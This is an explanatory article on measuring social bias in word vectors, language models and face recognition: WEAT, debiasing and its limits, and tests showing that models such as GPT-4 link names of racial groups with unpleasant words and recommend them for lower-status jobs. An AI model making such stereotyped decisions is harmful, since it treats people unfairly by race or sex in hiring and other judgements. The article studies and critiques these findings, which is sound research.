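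The WEAT scale is also compressed near the top. A *d* of 1.41 means that the two averages are about two within-set standard deviations apart, while a *d* of 1.81 means they are more than four apart. *d* also doesn't show how large the associations are. Dividing all four numbers in the flower example by ten would leave *d* at 1.64. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with one word in each set, the result is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities.

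A low score is even harder to interpret. If X and Y each contained one word at 0.2 and one at −0.2, *d* would be 0 even though every word leaned one way or the other. As Schröder and colleagues put it, WEAT can confirm that a particular stereotype exists in a model, but it can't prove the opposite. (Later researchers nevertheless used it to predict how biased a finished system would be, a change of purpose that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) criticises.)

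### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded vectors that the makers of GloVe had trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Using existing vectors made the study easier to repeat, kept the researchers from influencing the vectors, and meant that they were testing something developers really used. They also took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, because anyone who chooses the words freely can probably find a list that gives the desired answer.

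They then repeated all the tests with vectors from another method, word2vec, trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set (GloVe) | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
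| The same, with names from a hiring experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same, with a shorter attribute list | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
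| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

In every row, the associations in the GloVe vectors had the same direction as those found in people. The p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ for the first test of racial names to 0.018 for mathematics and arts. The flower and instrument tests served as a check on the method, because nearly everyone shares those associations and they offend no one. If WEAT had failed to detect them, its results on race and sex would have been little evidence of bias.

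These numbers shouldn't be compared with human ones, as the result for careers and families shows. It was the largest of the GloVe results and more than twice the effect in the corresponding IAT, which about 39,000 people took online. That IAT's effect, 0.72, was the smallest of the eight IATs in the study. This doesn't mean the web is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the test, because the GloVe figure depends on how much 16 first names differ from one another, while the human figure depends on differences among people.

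The word2vec results are less uniform. Caliskan and colleagues say that all but one of the word2vec tests had large and statistically significant effects, though effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.72 are not large even by the conventional standard. They suggest that the names were too rare in the smaller text to give reliable counts. This is plausible, particularly for the names of old people, but journalists may also write about people differently from the rest of the web. The two sets of vectors differ in both method and text, so comparing them can't determine the cause.

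The original IAT used 50 African American names and 50 European American names, but 18 of the African American names were too rare to include, even in 840 billion tokens of web text. Caliskan and colleagues removed them, along with 18 European American names chosen at random to keep the sets equal. They also dropped two names per set from the hiring experiment, which had compared employers' responses to résumés under different names. The shortage of these names is itself a bias in the training text, and counting can find it. The test also can't measure the associations of names such as Lashandra or Tameisha if the training text barely mentions them.

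It is hard to say whose associations the test picked up. The web text doesn't represent any one population, and *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) acknowledges that nobody carefully documented the exact data and processing behind the 2014 vectors. The paper does document its updated vectors, which developers still use where computing power or training text is scarce.

The associations can affect software built on the vectors. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the Science paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) imagine a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word's vector is. It would score a review lower if the actors had African American names. They also tried Google Translate on sentences in Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for men and women.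 "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." came out as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across 50 occupations, the gender association of the occupation's word vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun in the translation. This suggests that the translator and the vectors had learned from similar patterns in text, though it doesn't show that the translator used those vectors.

### Why reading and counting would have missed it

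As with the sentiment bias in C4, reading individual pages would not have revealed these patterns, because a wedding report that mentions Amy or a company announcement that mentions Steve is unobjectionable on its own.

Word vectors come from counts, but counting how often two words appear together can be a misleading measure of association, because people tend not to mention what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" much more common than "male quarterback". Those counts would suggest that nursing is more masculine than playing quarterback. In the vectors, "nurse" is closer to "female", because each word's position depends on all its neighbours, not just the other word in the pair.

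Caliskan and colleagues report that raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results in pilot work. Those pilots tested free associations, the words that come to mind when a person hears another word, so they are not directly comparable with WEAT. A plausible explanation is that most pairs of words appear together rarely or never, so a direct count for an uncommon name and a word like "sunrise" may rest on a handful of sentences. Compressing all the counts into 300 numbers per word means that evidence about one pair contributes to the estimates for many others. However, *d* describes the vectors and may overstate how strong the pattern is in the text itself.

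As with the word counts in C4, researchers have to choose what to compare. All ten tests checked for associations that psychologists had already studied, but Caliskan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use WEAT to try out a new hunch before recruiting people for an experiment.

### Analogies between men and women

Bolukbasi and colleagues, working at the same time, found gender stereotypes in the word2vec vectors by a different method. Differences between word vectors often correspond to relationships. If you subtract "woman" from "man", the result is close to what you get by subtracting "queen" from "king":

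man − woman ≈ king − queen

A program can therefore solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic produced "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" and "nurse" for "father is to doctor as mother is to what?"

A few striking examples could be flukes, so the researchers had a program generate analogies systematically. It looked for pairs of words, x and y, whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he":

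score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if x and y are close enough together; otherwise 0

The condition rules out pairs that are barely related. Ten American crowdworkers then judged each of 150 analogies. At least half of the workers rated 72 analogies as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half rated 29 as stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry" or "nurse" and "surgeon".

Roughly a fifth of the analogies were stereotyped, but this does not estimate how much of the language is, because the program picked the pairs that best fitted a contrast between "she" and "he". It also had to return two different words, so it could not return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem in their occupation results, which placed job titles along the line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro",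 "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and of 0.81 with positions in GloVe vectors from web text, so the pattern was not limited to one method or one collection of news.

Unlike WEAT, the analogy search can return word pairs that nobody thought to list. The researchers supplied only "she" and "he". But the search has no equivalent of WEAT's p-value, and people have to judge its output.

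Some of the bias was between words that aren't obviously gendered. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Deleting words such as "she" and "woman" from the vocabulary would leave that link in place.

### Accurate but unwelcome associations

Nurses in the United States are in fact mostly women, so a link between "nurse" and "she" could be a prejudice, a fact or both. Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, to compare such links with real statistics. It gives each word its own score:

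s(w, A, B) = [mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B] / std-dev cos(w, x) over A and B together

Here A contains female words and B contains male ones. The researchers calculated the score for 50 occupations and compared it with the percentage of women in each, using 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. They did the same for 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jordan, using the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. That correlation was 0.84.

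These correlations are strong for vectors that no one designed to hold employment figures. (Researchers at Stanford later compared vectors with census data across a century of American text, as Stanford News reported.) But the match is looser than it may seem. The vectors represent single words, so the researchers had to treat "chemical engineer" as "engineer" and leave out jobs they could not shorten. A correlation also shows only that the scores rise with the percentages, so the vectors could exaggerate every difference between men's and women's jobs and still have a correlation of 0.90.

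The accurate result and the stereotypes come from almost the same calculation. Narayanan writes in his summary of the draft, *Language necessarily contains human biases* (Princeton CITP), that some of the associations are prejudices, some are facts about the world and others are harmless, and that algorithms have no good way to tell them apart. The numbers for "nurse", for example, could reflect how many nurses are women or a belief about what women should do, and the calculation can't separate the two.

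Bryson says the study showed only that some biases reflect some aspects of historical reality. She was replying to someone who told her it had proved that prejudices are true. As a counterexample, she cites the IAT finding that people link "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left, although hardly anyone in Europe has believed this for centuries. The results on racial names are similar, because no statistic could make it correct to rate one group's names as more pleasant than another's.

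The two research teams disagreed about what to do with these associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues altered the vectors so that "nurse" would be equally close to "he" and "she" while "queen" stayed female. They were concerned about cases such as a search engine ranking a computer science student called John above an otherwise identical one called Mary. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that removing these associations also removes information, and that prejudice can return through proxies. They preferred to leave the vectors alone and control what a system does with them.

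They argued in part that "bias is meaning", which is doubtful. In a comment on Narayanan's post, Hal Daumé III objected that being male may correlate with being a doctor but isn't part of what "doctor" means. Bryson answered that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but she conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far.

Their practical argument doesn't depend on that claim. In the draft, they compare a program that assesses job applicants with one that estimates from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. The link between "nurse" and "she" would be harmful in the first program but is necessary in the second.

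## What the word-vector results led researchers to test next

After 2016, researchers first tested whether they could remove gender stereotypes from word vectors and keep everything else, as Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to do. The results led them to ask which texts the bias came from, how far to trust the association scores, and whether the same associations exist in large language models.

### Removing the gender direction

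Bolukbasi and colleagues began by finding the part of the vectors that represented gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some of the words have other meanings (people can "man" a station), but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. For every word that ought to be neutral, the method subtracts the part of its vector *w* that lies along this gender direction, *g*, and rescales the rest to a length of 1:

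new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

As an invented example, suppose that vectors have only three numbers and the gender direction *g* is (1, 0, 0). Setting the first number to zero and rescaling each vector to length 1 changes "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and "receptionist" from (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) to (0, 0.8, 0.6). Neither word leans towards "she" or "he" any more.

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender, which puts "babysit" equally close to both. This also removes useful distinctions, such as the fact that English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

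The method also has to leave gender-specific words like "queen" unchanged. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 such words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million.

The method worked in the researchers' own tests. Crowdworkers rated 19% of the 150 analogies from the original vectors as stereotyped, compared with 6% for the altered vectors. When asked "He is to doctor as she is to what?", the altered vectors produced "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by less than half a point.

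The list of exempt words was a weakness. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst found that it included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They also found that, among strongly gendered analogies, the procedure preserved 80% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones when it used the original list. When they chose the exempt words by their own method, it preserved 36.7% and 94.9%, respectively. These results make the fall from 19% to 6% look less secure. They don't quite contradict it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate new analogies from the altered vectors.

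### What the projection left behind

In the three-number example, "nurse" and "receptionist" had a cosine of 0.87 before the change and 0.80 after it. Neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but they are still close to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this kind of indirect bias. They reported that "receptionist" had moved down the list of occupations close to "softball", but they had no way to measure how much of the bias remained overall.

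Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tried to recover the original gender associations from the altered vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and had a clustering program sort all 1,000 into two groups using only how close their vectors were. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict which way another 4,000 had leaned. They repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that pushes gender information into one number of each vector during training so that developers can drop that number afterwards.

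| Test | Original word2vec | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing at random would give 50%, so both methods left most of the grouping in place, mostly because the projection removes so little of a typical occupation's vector. In the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, occupations had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction. For a word at that average, the projection removes about 0.6% of the vector's squared length. The other 99.4% still places "nurse" near "caregiver" and "teacher".

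Gonen and Goldberg also reran the three WEAT gender comparisons on the altered vectors, using first names in place of words like "girl" and "brother". All three associations were still statistically significant, though the one for science and arts was only barely so (p = 0.047).

The 1,000 words are the easiest to sort, and they include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would appear near other words about women even in fair text. So 92.5% isn't an estimate of how much prejudice survived. Still, a program that sorts résumés could learn from old decisions to prefer words that men tend to use, without relying on "he" or "she".

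Ethayarajh and colleagues gave a more favorable account of the projection method, proving that it can be equivalent to training on text in which every other word appears equally often with both members of each chosen pair. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly, that they have not been rescaled beforehand, and that the method removes every difference within the chosen pairs instead of one summary direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues met neither of the last two conditions. Even when all three hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so vectors that are neutral between "man" and "woman" may not be neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman".

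### Tracing a score to particular documents

If bias is hard to remove from finished vectors, it might be easier to remove from the training text. That requires knowing which documents cause the bias and how much of it comes from the text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues addressed the second point by comparing Wikipedia with word2vec vectors trained on it. They devised a measure that uses word counts to calculate how gendered a word's vector should be. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, so training had not added bias. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450, so the algorithm can strengthen bias that begins in the text. "Nurse" went from 0.190 towards the female side to 1.047, probably because it shares many neighbours with other words about women. The calculation relies on estimated constants,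 so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the documents responsible. They defined a document's contribution as the WEAT effect size of the full collection minus the effect size without that document:

ΔB = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here *w* stands for the original vectors and w̃ for the vectors that training would produce without the document. The researchers estimated w̃ using influence functions, a technique from statistics, because it isn't feasible to delete each article in twenty years of the New York Times and retrain each time.

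When training ends, each word's vector is at the point where the prediction error is lowest. Subtracting one document's word counts moves that point slightly, and the program can estimate its new position from the error's new slope and its curvature at the old point. Brunet and colleagues made this quick by treating everything except the word's own vector as fixed, so the program has to update only the WEAT words that appear in the document.

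The researchers checked the estimates by removing articles and retraining. They removed sets of articles because the effect of removing just one is too small to detect when the score varies between training runs even on identical text. The estimated and actual changes agreed almost perfectly in rank and proportion (r² of at least 0.985), though the estimates were too small when a removal reversed the bias. Removing randomly chosen sets changed the score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for sets chosen by the method. On a collection of Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents ranked highest by a simpler method based on word counts cut the association between science and men by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by the new method cut it by 40%.

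In word vectors trained on New York Times articles, the science and arts test gave an effect size of 1.14. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Most of the influential articles had the effect one would expect. Reports on the work of male scientists and engineers strengthened the association, as did an article listing 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for those words would have missed them.

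Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective lists. A few documents can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and WEAT gives that word the same weight as a common one. How far a word moved was closely related to how rare it was (r² = 0.828). It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a newspaper can fix its gender bias by deleting one article in 1,400. The removals also affected word2vec vectors, not just GloVe ones. Taking out 10,000 articles, still less than 1% of the total, lowered the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11. But that test used the same word lists, so it can't show whether other words about science had changed as much.

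### How much depends on the word lists

Researchers already had reason to doubt the word lists, because Ethayarajh and colleagues had shown that changing the attribute words could reverse a result. In their example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". They describe both results as highly significant. The p-values mean little with only one word in each target set, but the reversal is still a reason to be cautious about short lists.

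Ethayarajh and colleagues also found a flaw in WEAT that longer word lists don't fix. The length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. A neutral word will therefore seem closer to one attribute than to the other unless both attributes are equally frequent in the text. "Man" and "woman" are roughly balanced in most collections, but a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones may not be. They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof shows that it can report a bias where none exists, but a difference in frequency could presumably also cancel out a real one.

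In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias, seven of which had reused lists from earlier bias research. Some lists contained prejudices of their own. One for ugliness included "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom". Others could hardly have measured anything. For example, the surnames Harris and Robinson appeared in both a list meant to represent Black people and the matching list for white people. Antoniak and Mimno scored how well paired lists could be separated, from 0 to 1, and the surname lists scored 0.05, compared with 0.93 for lists of words for careers and families.

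Researchers then took six lists of female words from published work and measured how close each was to unpleasant words. In vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, the lists gave similar results. In vectors trained on reviews of history and biography, the results varied widely. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how biased the same reviews were because they used different published lists.

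The size of the text collection also affects WEAT results. One of WEAT's harmless checks, which compares how pleasant the associations of musical instruments and weapons are, gave a score of 1.53 in the original web vectors. Brunet and colleagues got 0.108 on Simple English Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 0.213 between training runs. If WEAT can't detect the common preference for instruments over weapons in a collection, it can't show that the collection is free of racial bias.

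Translating WEAT adds further problems. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) translated it into six other languages in *Are We Consistently Biased?* In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues report that the Spanish version kept names like Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. Most of its nouns for science and the arts were also grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender have closer vectors, so the test partly measured grammar.

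### Whether the score predicts harm

By 2020 researchers commonly used WEAT to judge whether they had made a system fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers from that year's main conferences that used WEAT or its sentence version. They knew of no study that had checked whether a lower score meant less bias in the finished system.

Researchers tested whether WEAT predicts harm using hundreds of trained models. In each experiment, they trained word vectors, built a working system on them, and measured both the vectors' WEAT score and the system's harm. They then altered the vectors to make the stereotypes weaker or stronger and took both measurements again. If WEAT predicts harm, the two should rise and fall together.

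One type of system worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased system will choose the nurse. This task was the most favourable case for WEAT, because its word lists and the test sentences both involve careers. WEAT scores were moderately correlated with the system's bias when it used word2vec, but not when it used fastText, a similar method that builds word vectors from fragments of words.

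The other type of system detected hate speech on Twitter. In English, WEAT scores had no overall relationship with the system's bias. When the researchers measured bias using the share of hateful tweets the system caught, the correlation was positive if they had altered the finished vectors and negative if they had altered the training text, so the two correlations cancelled out. In Spanish, even with corrected word lists, bias against women did not correlate positively with WEAT scores in any condition.

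The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more than the score. Before any alteration, precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women in the English systems built on fastText, but 4 points lower in those built on word2vec.

One possible objection to this comparison is that the words in WEAT weren't the words that mattered to each system. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-examined the question using word lists taken from the system tests. It then found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or no correlation for hate speech. The paper also warns against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the system. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the pronoun system's accuracy differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to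 1, between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a different internal measure of bias, which earlier work had found to correlate strongly with the behaviour of finished systems. The earlier researchers had calculated the measure on the same dataset they used to test the systems. When the new study calculated it on another dataset, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025).

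An association score can predict a system's behaviour if it uses the right words, but finding those words may require test data that a developer could use to measure the behaviour directly, in which case the score saves little work. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human writing, and none of their experiments are evidence against that use, which is close to what Caliskan and colleagues designed it to do.

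### Sentences and words in context

From 2018, developers increasingly replaced word vectors with models such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in every sentence. "Nurse" has one vector in "the nurse took my pulse" and another in "to nurse a grudge," so there is no single vector for WEAT to test.

May, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried the simplest solution in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each WEAT word into a bland sentence, such as "This is a nurse", and runs the usual calculation on vectors for whole sentences. They found many significant associations, but fewer than in older models. The results also varied with the wording and the model in ways that made little sense, and they suggested two possible reasons. The bland sentences may not be neutral for a model that has seen some of them more often than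 others, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of closeness for such models, in which case a low SEAT score would not show that a model is unbiased.

Such scores are hard to interpret. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) applied SEAT to a version of BERT from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias, and found no significant bias in four of six tests. The paper takes this as evidence that SEAT doesn't work on BERT, but it could equally mean that the removal had worked, and SEAT scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

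Guo and Caliskan (2021) replaced the bland sentences with real ones. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), as *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes it, takes each word's vectors from 10,000 random sentences on Reddit. It picks one vector per word, calculates the WEAT effect size, and repeats this with many other picks. The final score is a weighted average of the results:

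CES = Σ vᵢ · ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ

ESᵢ is the effect size for one set of picks, and vᵢ is a weight that is smaller for less certain results. Averaging avoids depending on a single sentence, but it can hide differences between contexts, since an association could be strong in some and reversed in others. The average also depends on who writes on Reddit. In the 2022 study, only one of the tests detected bias in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. That test compared career and family words, and its combined effect size was close to 0.5.

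Researchers also have to choose which layers to take word vectors from, because these models produce a new vector for each word at every layer. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which extends WEAT across many languages, found that averaging over all the layers was the most sensitive choice in every language. That choice may not be the most accurate, and nobody has an independent measure of the true bias to compare it with.

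In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) applied CEAT and related tests to text written by five recent models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet. They asked each model the same questions with and without a persona, such as an elderly immigrant woman who runs a small business. The personas shifted the scores, even for some models that had looked neutral without one. The study is small, with 260 sentences in its reference collection. Its vectors come from RoBERTa rather than from the five models, so the scores will partly reflect whatever RoBERTa learned, but the differences between models are still informative.

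### Asking the model to pair the words

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the internal values of their main models, so researchers often use another model's vectors instead. Developers also train these models to avoid offensive answers, which might change a model's answers without changing its underlying associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems by returning to the psychologists' original idea and testing only behaviour.

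The researchers first confirmed that GPT-4 passed the usual bias tests. One of these, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), contains questions that the model can't answer from the information given, such as which of two people was bad with technology. GPT-4 correctly replied to 98% of them that it didn't have enough information. It also wrote about different groups in a similar tone and treated them almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

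Their own test gives the model a list of words and two names, say Julia and Ben, and tells it to write one of the names after each word. Half of the words might concern home and family, and the other half work. The score adds the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype to the share of Ben's words that fit it, and subtracts 1:

bias = (Julia's home words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's work words / all Ben's words) − 1

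A score of 0 means no overall pattern, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 had to divide 14 school subjects between "boy" and "girl", and it gave seven to each. Five of the subjects it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of those it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. (The paper says that GPT-4 was "250% more likely" to link science with boys, but five is 150% more than two.) In another example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives a score of 1.

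Bai and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca. They used more than 33,000 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. Race produced the strongest associations, and larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones. The bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people.

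With so many prompts, even a tiny average bias would be statistically significant, so the size of the scores matters more than the p-values. The examples from GPT-4 suggest that some associations were very strong. But all eight models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the models companies sell today.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

At least part of the gap exists because BBQ lets a model decline to answer and the association test doesn't. That is a simpler explanation than models hiding their real opinions as a person might, and Bai and colleagues say they don't mean to compare models to people in that way.

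The scoring increases the difference. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, give BBQ's formula for questions without enough information:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

Only cases in which the model names somebody count toward the share, so a model that correctly declines 98% of the time can't score above 0.02, even if all its other answers are stereotypes. The share is a reasonable measure of how often the model does harm, but it gives almost no information about what the model would choose if it had to. The association test measures that forced choice, but not how often real users force one.

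Liang and Mahmoud ran both tests on GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Bias scores were generally highest in Arabic and Spanish, and lower in Chinese and English. On BBQ's unanswerable questions, gender bias was highest in Arabic, at 0.22. Age had the lowest bias of any type on BBQ but the highest on the association test, so an auditor who relied on BBQ would have given age the lowest priority.

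The comparison between languages is less reliable than the one between tests. The researchers translated everything with DeepL, an automatic translator, and used only the first 100 BBQ questions in each category. Literal translation had already spoiled the Spanish version of WEAT, and some of the difference between Arabic and English may come from the translation.

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the association test with reasoning switched on and off, using stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all. A score from one mode therefore can't be used for the other, even though the model and its training data are the same.

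### From word pairs to decisions

As with WEAT, scores on the new test may not predict behaviour, so Bai and colleagues paired it with a test of decisions. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running one workshop on weddings and another on management, and then says who should lead each. In others, the model decides which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one.

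The models made stereotyped decisions on 19 of the 21 topics, though the bias was weaker than in the word pairings. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for the lower-status jobs. The word pairings had shown no bias for Asian and Hispanic names, so the two tests disagreed there, and the word pairings alone would have given no warning of the biased decisions. Models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

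An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the word pairings correlated more strongly with decisions than a measure based on word vectors did. The researchers put both tasks into a single prompt so that they could match each decision with a set of word pairings, as psychologists do with individual people. But this meant the model had its own word pairings in context when it made the decision, and it may simply have stayed consistent with them. The paper also reports that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it didn't have to compare two people, so the results may not apply to a system that assesses applicants one at a time.

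More recent evidence is less favourable. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that the status a model associates with a group does not reliably predict whether its decisions will be biased. It also notes, in reviewing earlier work, that different tests of a model's associations can give conflicting results, and that a developer can improve a model's score without changing how it behaves.

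## Comparing error rates between groups: face recognition

Association scores turned out to be a poor guide to how a finished system behaves. A more direct test is to give the system examples with known answers and count its mistakes separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregation. Face recognition suits this method because the right answer is rarely in doubt. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't. (Auditors of hiring software usually compare selection rates instead, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.)

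In an invented example, a program guesses the sex of 1,000 people from their photographs and gets 971 right:

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |
| All women | 350 | 21 | 6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The program fails on almost a third of darker-skinned women, but its overall error rate is only 2.9% because they appear in too few photographs to affect it much. Splitting the results by sex or by skin type alone reveals a problem but greatly understates it, because most of the women in the set have lighter skin and most of the darker-skinned people are men. The high failure rate for darker-skinned women appears only when the results are split by both attributes at once. That rate is a rough estimate because the group is so small. With 15 errors in 50, the true rate could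 plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, much as GloVe does with words, and scores how similar two lists are. Whoever runs the program chooses a threshold, and the program treats any score above it as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

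Some systems compare one photograph with one other, as a passport gate does. Others search a whole database for the person in a "probe" photograph, which gives the program many more chances to be wrong. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* images is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

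If *p*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in ten million, a search of 180,000 images will produce at least one false match 1.8% of the time, and a search of 19 million will produce at least one 85% of the time. A larger database therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the same false positive rate per search.

The harm from each error also depends on how the system is used. A false negative at a passport gate delays a traveller. A false positive in a police search can make an uninvolved person whose photograph is in the database a possible suspect.

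### Gender Shades and the first large tests

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which made it standard for these audits to compare groups that combine traits, such as darker-skinned women. Existing test sets were poorly suited to revealing the problem they suspected, because most of the people in them had lighter skin. The share was 79.6% in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience, two of the best-known sets. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale.

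The paper "Gender Shades" tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photo. Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the first audit's test and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

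| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
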